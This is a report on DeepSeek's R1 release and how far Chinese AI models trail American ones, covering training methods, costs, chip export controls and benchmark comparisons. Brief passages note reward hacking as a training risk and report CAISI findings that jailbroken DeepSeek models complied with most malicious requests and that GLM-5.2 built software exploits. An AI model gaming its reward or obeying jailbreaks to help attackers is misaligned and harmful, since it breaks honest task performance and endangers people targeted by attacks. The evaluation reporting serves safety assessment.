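# Chinese frontier AI capabilities and the DeepSeek moment of January 2025

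## DeepSeek's releases and the reaction of January 2025

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, China, released a language model called R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored about as well on published tests as o1, the best reasoning model that the American company OpenAI then sold to developers. DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price and let anyone download the model. A week later Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a single day. The episode became known as the "DeepSeek moment".

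The capability of Chinese models matters to AI policy because the strength of the race argument partly depends on it. According to this argument, the United States should not slow AI development for the sake of safety, because Chinese companies would carry on and China would take the lead. If the United States led by several years, it could pause for some months and stay ahead, but the same pause might use up a lead of a few months.

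### The companies and their open weights

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading. High-Flyer spun DeepSeek off in May 2023 and funded it with its own money, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). Outside investors had little interest at the time in an AI company without a business model. By January 2025 DeepSeek had about 150 employees, all recruited in China and many of them graduates of Peking University and Zhejiang University.

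Three other Chinese developers matter as much as DeepSeek to the later story. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes GLM.

All four have published open-weight models. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. When a company publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it or train it further, and the company cannot take it back. OpenAI did not publish o1's weights, so customers could only pay to send it questions and get answers. Companies decide release by release whether to publish weights. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship closed, as Stan (2026) reported in November in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. DeepSeek has now set conditions for publishing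 future weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

### V3, the base model

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a model it had announced on 26 December 2024. Like every large language model, V3 began with pretraining, in which the model reads text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the correct tokens more likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 14.8 trillion tokens of training text for this stage and puts the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million.

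V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, on any one token, because it has a mixture-of-experts design. In each of 58 layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of computation with 257 small ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. For each of the other 256, a router scores how well the token's internal representation matches a vector that the model has learned for that expert. The eight experts with the highest scores also process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, calculated that 58 layers with 256 experts each, and three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers per expert, come to about 654 billion parameters, so nearly all of the model's parameters are in experts that are idle for most tokens.

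A known problem with mixture-of-experts models is that the router may overuse a few experts while the rest learn little. DeepSeek addressed this by adding a small correction to each expert's score. After every training step, the program lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The correction affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs receive.

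Computation per token falls roughly with the number of active parameters, which makes V3 cheap to train and run for its size, but the hardware must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. V3 also saves memory by storing a compressed version of the text it has already processed. Patel and colleagues estimate that this technique, which comes from DeepSeek's previous model, cuts that storage by about 93%.

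### From V3 to R1

A freshly pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably work through hard problems. OpenAI's o1 had shown in September 2024 that a model does much better in mathematics and programming if it writes out its reasoning at length before answering, and that reinforcement learning can produce this behavior. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

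Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek did it. For each question the model writes a group of answers. A program gives each answer a reward *r* by fixed rules: does the final number match the solution, does the code pass its tests, does the working stand in its proper place? The program then compares each answer with its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

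Here *G* is the number of answers and *A* is how strongly training should push towards answer *i* or away from it. Suppose the model writes 64 answers and 16 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so *A* is about +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Two other terms in the training formula keep the model from changing too much at a time. If all 64 answers are wrong, the model can't learn anything from comparing them, which is why the quality of V3 mattered so much. Epoch AI thought that getting a strong, cheap and fast base model was most of the difficulty, since reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

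DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to score the model's answers, because over a long training run the model may find answers that score well without being correct, a failure known as reward hacking.

The researchers first applied this method directly to V3's base model, with no worked examples from humans. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to go back over its own steps, though nobody had programmed it to. But its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long step-by-step reasoning and ran reinforcement learning again. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 samples of reasoning, kept the good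 ones, added about 200,000 samples on other tasks and retrained the base model on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well as problems with checkable answers.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 samples, a procedure called distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of a stronger one. Reasoning ability turned out to be fairly easy to transfer this way. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after distillation, higher than the same model scored when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly.

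### R1 against o1

Guo and colleagues gave scores for R1 and o1 on 11 rows of benchmarks, or standard tests. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. The scores are percentages except for the Codeforces rating.

| Benchmark | What it tests | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge in many subjects | **91.8** | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | **75.7** | 71.5 |
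| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | **47.0** | 30.1 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with some arithmetic | 90.2 | **92.2** |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2 | **79.8** |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics, mostly easier | 96.4 | **97.3** |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 63.4 | **65.9** |
| Codeforces, percentile | Programming contests against humans | **96.6** | 96.3 |
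| Codeforces, rating | The same contests, as a chess-style rating | **2061** | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 48.9 | **49.2** |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | **61.7** | 53.3 |

o1 leads in six rows and R1 in five. Count Codeforces once and the tally is even. The margins are less even: R1 is never ahead by more than 2.5 points, while o1 is ahead by 8 on Aider-Polyglot and by 17 on SimpleQA. R1 had caught up in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best, and was well behind in recalling facts.

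Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall than these figures suggest, because laboratories tend to publish tests on which their own models do well. R1 trails in more than half of the rows above, so Patel and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote that DeepSeek left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead. They made a better point in noting that OpenAI had already shown results for o3, the successor to o1, which was well ahead of both models. R1 equalled the best reasoning model that OpenAI was selling through its API, but not the best one it had.

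The two models differed most in price. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to profit margins, with DeepSeek selling R1 at close to the cost of running it and OpenAI adding a large markup. Epoch did not believe that R1 was inherently that much more efficient to run, and its best guess was that DeepSeek still trailed the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. It also said that R1 might produce shorter chains of reasoning, but that would reduce the cost of a whole task, not the price per token.

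Other prices from the time are consistent with this explanation. DeepSeek listed V3 at $1.10 per million output tokens, half its price for R1. The two models have the same architecture, so price depended on more than architecture. Patel and colleagues also thought that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers, and pointed out that Google's reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, was cheaper still. An American company could evidently offer cheap reasoning too. The explanation remains an inference, however, because OpenAI has never published o1's size or running cost.

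### The last week of January

Specialists noticed DeepSeek a month before the general public and the stock market did. When V3 came out, the software developer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, called its low training cost the most interesting detail in the paper. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who wrote that if V3 held up in further tests it would be "a highly impressive display of research and engineering under resource constraints". Patel and colleagues had been writing about DeepSeek for months, but said the American public had not cared.

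DeepSeek launched a free chat app on 15 January 2025 and released R1 five days later. By Monday 27 January the app was the top free app in Apple's American store, ahead of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The day before, Marc Andreessen, one of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capitalists, wrote on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into the space race.

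On Monday, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, which took nearly $600 billion off the company's value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then. Investors reasoned that if a Chinese company could train such a good model for under $6 million, AI companies would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. That figure had been published a month earlier and was for V3. Patel and colleagues, writing that Friday, thought the reverse was true, because cheaper models were already increasing demand and the price of renting Nvidia's chips was rising.

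That same Monday, President Donald Trump, a week into his second term, told Republican members of Congress in Florida that DeepSeek's release was "a wake-up call for our industries" and that American companies needed to concentrate on winning. By the end of the week, according to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek had more daily traffic than Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

It is not obvious why R1 had this effect and V3 did not. The free app surely helped, as did the comparison with o1, which a newspaper could explain in one sentence. Patel and colleagues noted that Google's cheaper model received none of the attention, although it came out a month before R1 and beat it on the few benchmarks that Google had published. They attributed this partly to Google's poor marketing and partly to surprise that R1 was Chinese.

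### Chinese releases since R1

The largest Chinese models have since grown to about four times the size of V3. The biggest in the table below is Kimi K3, whose launch was covered in July by Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). DeepSeek (2026) gave the sizes of the two V4 models in its April announcement, and DeepSeek (2026) gave the size of V4.1-Flash in September. The Qwen3.8 figure comes from TechNode's *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026), and Stan gives the same size for Qwen4-Max, the newest flagship as of early December 2026. After K3's debut, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* listed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 among its rivals. GLM-5.3 was out by September, when China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) mentioned it.

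| Date | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Qwen3 (largest version) | 235 billion, 22 billion active |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion, 32 billion active |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion, 32 billion active |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro (preview) | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Flash (preview) | 284 billion, 13 billion active |
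| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, 8 billion active for input and 16 billion for output |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion |

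## What the models cost to train and how many chips Chinese labs have

DeepSeek gave $5.576 million as the cost of one training run, but the investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 took it to be the cost of a frontier model. A lab also pays for the experiments that come before the run, which usually cost several times as much. The number of chips in China limits how many labs can work at this level and how many customers they can serve, but a country short of chips can still have enough for one company to train one good model.

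### The V3 run

DeepSeek estimated the cost of training V3 by multiplying GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) by a rental price. It used H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The full 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 2.664 million GPU-hours, a little under two months. Extending the length of text that V3 could handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the final stages, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, which at $2 each comes to $5.576 million.

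The $2 is an assumption. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, used $1.50 to $3.00 for similar chips. At those prices, the V3 run would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

Anyone can check the GPU-hours against the size of the model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. For V3 this gives

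$$6 \times 37\ \text{billion} \times 14.8\ \text{trillion} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

An H800 can perform at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so 2.664 million GPU-hours could in theory have supplied 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek used about 23% of that.

Many people suspected DeepSeek of hiding most of the cost. Epoch AI found this implausible and thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design, since 23% is an unimpressive rate of chip use. Traffic between chips probably kept the rate down. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over many chips, so each token's data had to travel to eight experts in each of 58 layers. Epoch calculated that these outward trips alone could have taken more than 11 days over the run. With the return trips and the second pass that adjusts the weights, communication could have taken longer than the whole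 run did. DeepSeek limited these delays by computing while data were in transit and by favoring experts on nearby chips.

V3's quality also made people doubt the figure. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much computation in training as V3 and scored clearly worse. Epoch attributed the gap to Llama lacking many of V3's architectural improvements, and said DeepSeek might also have had better training data.

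### R1's added training

Epoch estimated in January 2025 that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $1 million in chip time. DeepSeek had not said how many questions and answers it used in each training step, so Epoch took those numbers from an earlier DeepSeek paper and warned that they were the estimate's biggest source of error. DeepSeek published its own figure of $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour, when the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

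| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* pointed out that this figure comes on top of the much larger cost of V3. Together they come to about $5.9 million. That total excludes preparatory work on a smaller model, which DeepSeek did on older A100 chips.

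Patel and colleagues had argued in January that the first version of the paper omitted R1's compute on purpose, because readers could have inferred from it that DeepSeek owned more chips than it disclosed. If the later figure is right, R1's added training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's training, so publishing it would have been little evidence of undisclosed chips.

### From one run to a research budget

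The V3 report states that its total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries. Renting a chip for an hour costs a small fraction of its purchase price, so a company that wants its own cluster needs far more money up front than the price of a training run.

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, and that operating them cost another $944 million. They also estimated that DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. These are outside estimates from SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market. The H100 figure is the most contentious because American rules barred the sale of those chips to China. The Decoder noted that US officials had also suspected DeepSeek of having H100s.

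The estimate, if correct, is compatible with the V3 figure. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be about 4% of the total, and the two companies also used their chips for trading, research and serving customers. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure "wrong", which is a fair criticism of the headlines but not of DeepSeek, which had said what the figure left out.

Two other Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, provided firmer evidence on research budgets in January 2026, when they listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated how much of that spending went into the final training runs of released models and compared the result with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

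| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. The shares are rough estimates, and MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about its video models, without which it would be about 12%. If DeepSeek's share was between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, a run like V3 would imply research computing of about $25 million to $58 million.

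Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can learn from the leaders what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The amounts spent differ much more than the shares. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research computing as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax.

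### Kimi, Qwen and the American models

The formula used for V3 works for any model whose developer publishes its active parameters and training tokens. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than V3. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so the largest version, with 22 billion active parameters, took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

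Dollar costs are harder to find. In November 2025, CNBC cited an unnamed source as saying that Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said this was not an official number. The figure is plausible for a final training run of K2's size, but it is unconfirmed and it is unclear what it covers. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 gave no cost.

American companies don't publish parameter or training token counts for their best models, so outsiders estimate training computation from clues such as the size of a company's clusters. Epoch AI's database lists roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, about 150 times as much as V3. Epoch labels two other estimates as speculative: somewhat under 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, and about 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose active parameter count Alibaba has not disclosed. If these estimates are even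 roughly right, the biggest American runs of 2025 used many times as much computation as the biggest Chinese ones, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's runs were small even by Chinese standards.

### Which chips China could buy

The US Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 but allowed powerful chips with slower connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the H800, which computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. The slower data exchange is partly why DeepSeek put so much work into communication between chips. High-Flyer had already bought 10,000 A100s in 2021.

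In October 2023 the department restricted the H800 as well. Nvidia then made the H20 for China. It computes much more slowly than the H100 but has more and faster memory, which makes it better suited to running models than to training them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticized officials for taking months to act on such chips despite warnings. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that every leading AI chip needs.

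The second Trump administration paused H20 exports to China in April 2025, then reversed course after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president, according to City Journal. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were only about 1.5 times as cost-effective for training as the H200, so a Chinese lab with enough H200s could match an American training cluster by paying 50% more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

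Smugglers have also supplied chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated in December that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China.

### The gap in computing power

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) puts American computing power at roughly six times the total available to Chinese firms. A 2025 Epoch AI survey of large AI clusters gave the United States about 75% of the world's computing power and China about 15%, but it covered only a minority of the world's chips.

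Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents so they can add them up. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. This measure ignores memory, connections between chips and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese chips.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on satellite images, worked out how much electricity the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval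 of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye rate each chip at 0.76 of an H100, so the total is about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 60% of Colossus 2's computing power.

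Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is weaker. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the two differences and finds that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of each chip will matter more, because Huawei can't use the most advanced manufacturing.

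Chinese labs use Huawei's chips more readily for running models than for training them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to unstable, poorly documented software, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Huawei said it had worked closely with DeepSeek so that V4 would run on its whole range of Ascend chips. It also said its processors had played some part in training the model, but Quartz (2026) reported that the size of that part is not publicly known.

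Chinese chips show signs of progress in training. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* reports the team's claim that it ran the later training stages of a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on at least 1,000 910Cs. Those stages usually need much less computation than pretraining. The delivery and shopping company Meituan has made the bigger claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

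### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

For years the export controls covered chip sales but left Chinese companies free to rent chips in other countries. A company in Malaysia reportedly operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, October 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign computing at one million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than the total for all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March.

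On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring overseas data centers to get a license before supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The rule took effect three days later. It also adds license requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, most of them in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

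Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said the new rule could delay the release to 2027, although the model was already late for other reasons. These are the companies' expectations from the rule's first week, and the actual delays will depend on how strictly officials enforce it.

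Chinese labs are also short of computing power for serving customers. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports in November that DeepSeek was cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for non-paying users.

Rhodium Group modeled two paths to 2030. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the American advantage peaks at 7 times in 2027, then falls by 2030 to 5 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly or 3 times if it grows fast. If Washington enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses, the advantage reaches 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the advantage is 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows fast. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two paths is most likely.

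### Getting more from each chip

A lab with few chips can try to get more out of each one. DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design for V3 and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which takes less memory and lets the chip do more operations per second. It also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, so the model learned more from the same text. Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.4 in November 2026, building on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. It says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

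Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. If so, a training run with K3's methods does as well as one with K2's methods and 2.5 times the computation. For a company that can't buy more chips, this is like having 2.5 times as many.

But K3 came out a year after K2, and a 2.5-fold gain is not fast for a year. Patel and colleagues cited estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year across the industry, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the rate might be as high as tenfold. American labs make such gains too, and apply them to more chips. They can also read what Chinese labs publish, and Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately.

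## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most estimates from mid-2026 put released Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, although American companies have about six times as much computing power. The estimates differ because analysts choose different tests, compare different models and count the months differently.

### Lag, score gap and catch-up time

A capability lag is the number of months since an American model first reached the score that the best Chinese model has now. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

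Converting a score gap between two models into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. A 7-point gap therefore equals 14 months at the slower pace and 6 months at the faster one.

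The time China will need to reach today's best American model is different from the lag, because it is a forecast that depends on future chips, money and methods. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated in July that Chinese models were four to five months behind but would need 9 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected organizations in April.

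Other studies measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI found that this lag is very similar to China's lag behind the US, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. The two lags will diverge if more Chinese companies keep their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Models eventually score close to 100% on any given benchmark, so no single test can track the lag for years. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, both get round this with item response theory, a method from the design of school and psychological tests. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions:

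$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves task } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of succeeding. A program estimates both by finding the values that best reproduce all the recorded successes and failures. As long as the tests overlap enough, two models can be compared even if they were not given exactly the same ones.

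CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In its evaluation of May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1260. The difference of 460 points gives

$$10^{460/400} \approx 14$$

GPT-5.5 thus has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds on any task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93% of the time. The difference in percentage points depends heavily on how hard the task is:

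| V4 Pro's success rate | GPT-5.5's expected rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 95% | 99.6% | 5 |

ECI uses a model's total score on each benchmark instead of its results on single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty (the capability at which a model would score 50%) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores only models with results from at least four benchmarks. It recalculates all scores as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly.

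### Measurements from 2023 to July 2026

Epoch AI calculated how many months the best Chinese model trailed the best American one on each day since 2023. It measured the time since the best American model had scored no higher than the Chinese one, counting scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

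In September 2025, CAISI compared R1, its May update and DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In November, CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only modestly better than V3.1. Kimi beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, 93% to 92%, but solved only 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test, where GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI did not estimate the gap in months in either evaluation.

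For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its method was generous to open models. Epoch recalculated ECI many times on random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When the open model's main score had to be higher, the lag was six months. Six months seems the better estimate because the average score gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace.

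CAISI first estimated the lag in months on 1 May 2026, when it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind American models, level with GPT-5. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older than GLM-5.2. The lag may not have shrunk by two months, because CAISI had changed its tests. The May evaluation gave equal weight to five subject areas, including abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did badly on the only test listed. The results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract reasoning test.

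In cybersecurity alone, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same result with its own 70 narrow tests. AISI put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

CAISI also tests safeguards. In 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals altogether.

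### Why tests disagreed about DeepSeek V4 Pro

In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months older. CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months. Its results on individual tests explain most of the difference between the two estimates.

| Test | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
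| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract visual puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated) |

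Every model now scores close to the maximum in school mathematics. Even the small GPT-5.4 mini scored at least 90%, so these tests barely distinguish good models from better ones. V4 Pro fell far behind on the last three tests, none of which DeepSeek had reported. Developers can choose which public tests to report and tune their models to do well on them, but they can't do this with tests they have never seen. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and thinks such tuning is a plausible reason.

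CAISI's choice of tests is also open to suspicion. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to its first DeepSeek evaluation by announcing that "American AI dominates". Outsiders can't check PortBench because it is unpublished. And because subject areas were weighted equally, one poor result on abstract puzzles counted as much as three good ones in mathematics. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. If so, it didn't pick tests because V4 Pro had failed them, but the suite could still happen to suit American models.

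Epoch's scores are good evidence that CAISI's choice of tests did not distort its result much. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a largely different set of tests, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores 149.2 on it, just below GPT-5's 150. But GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models released the same month as V4 Pro, scored about 151. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is therefore sound for DeepSeek but probably too long for China as a whole.

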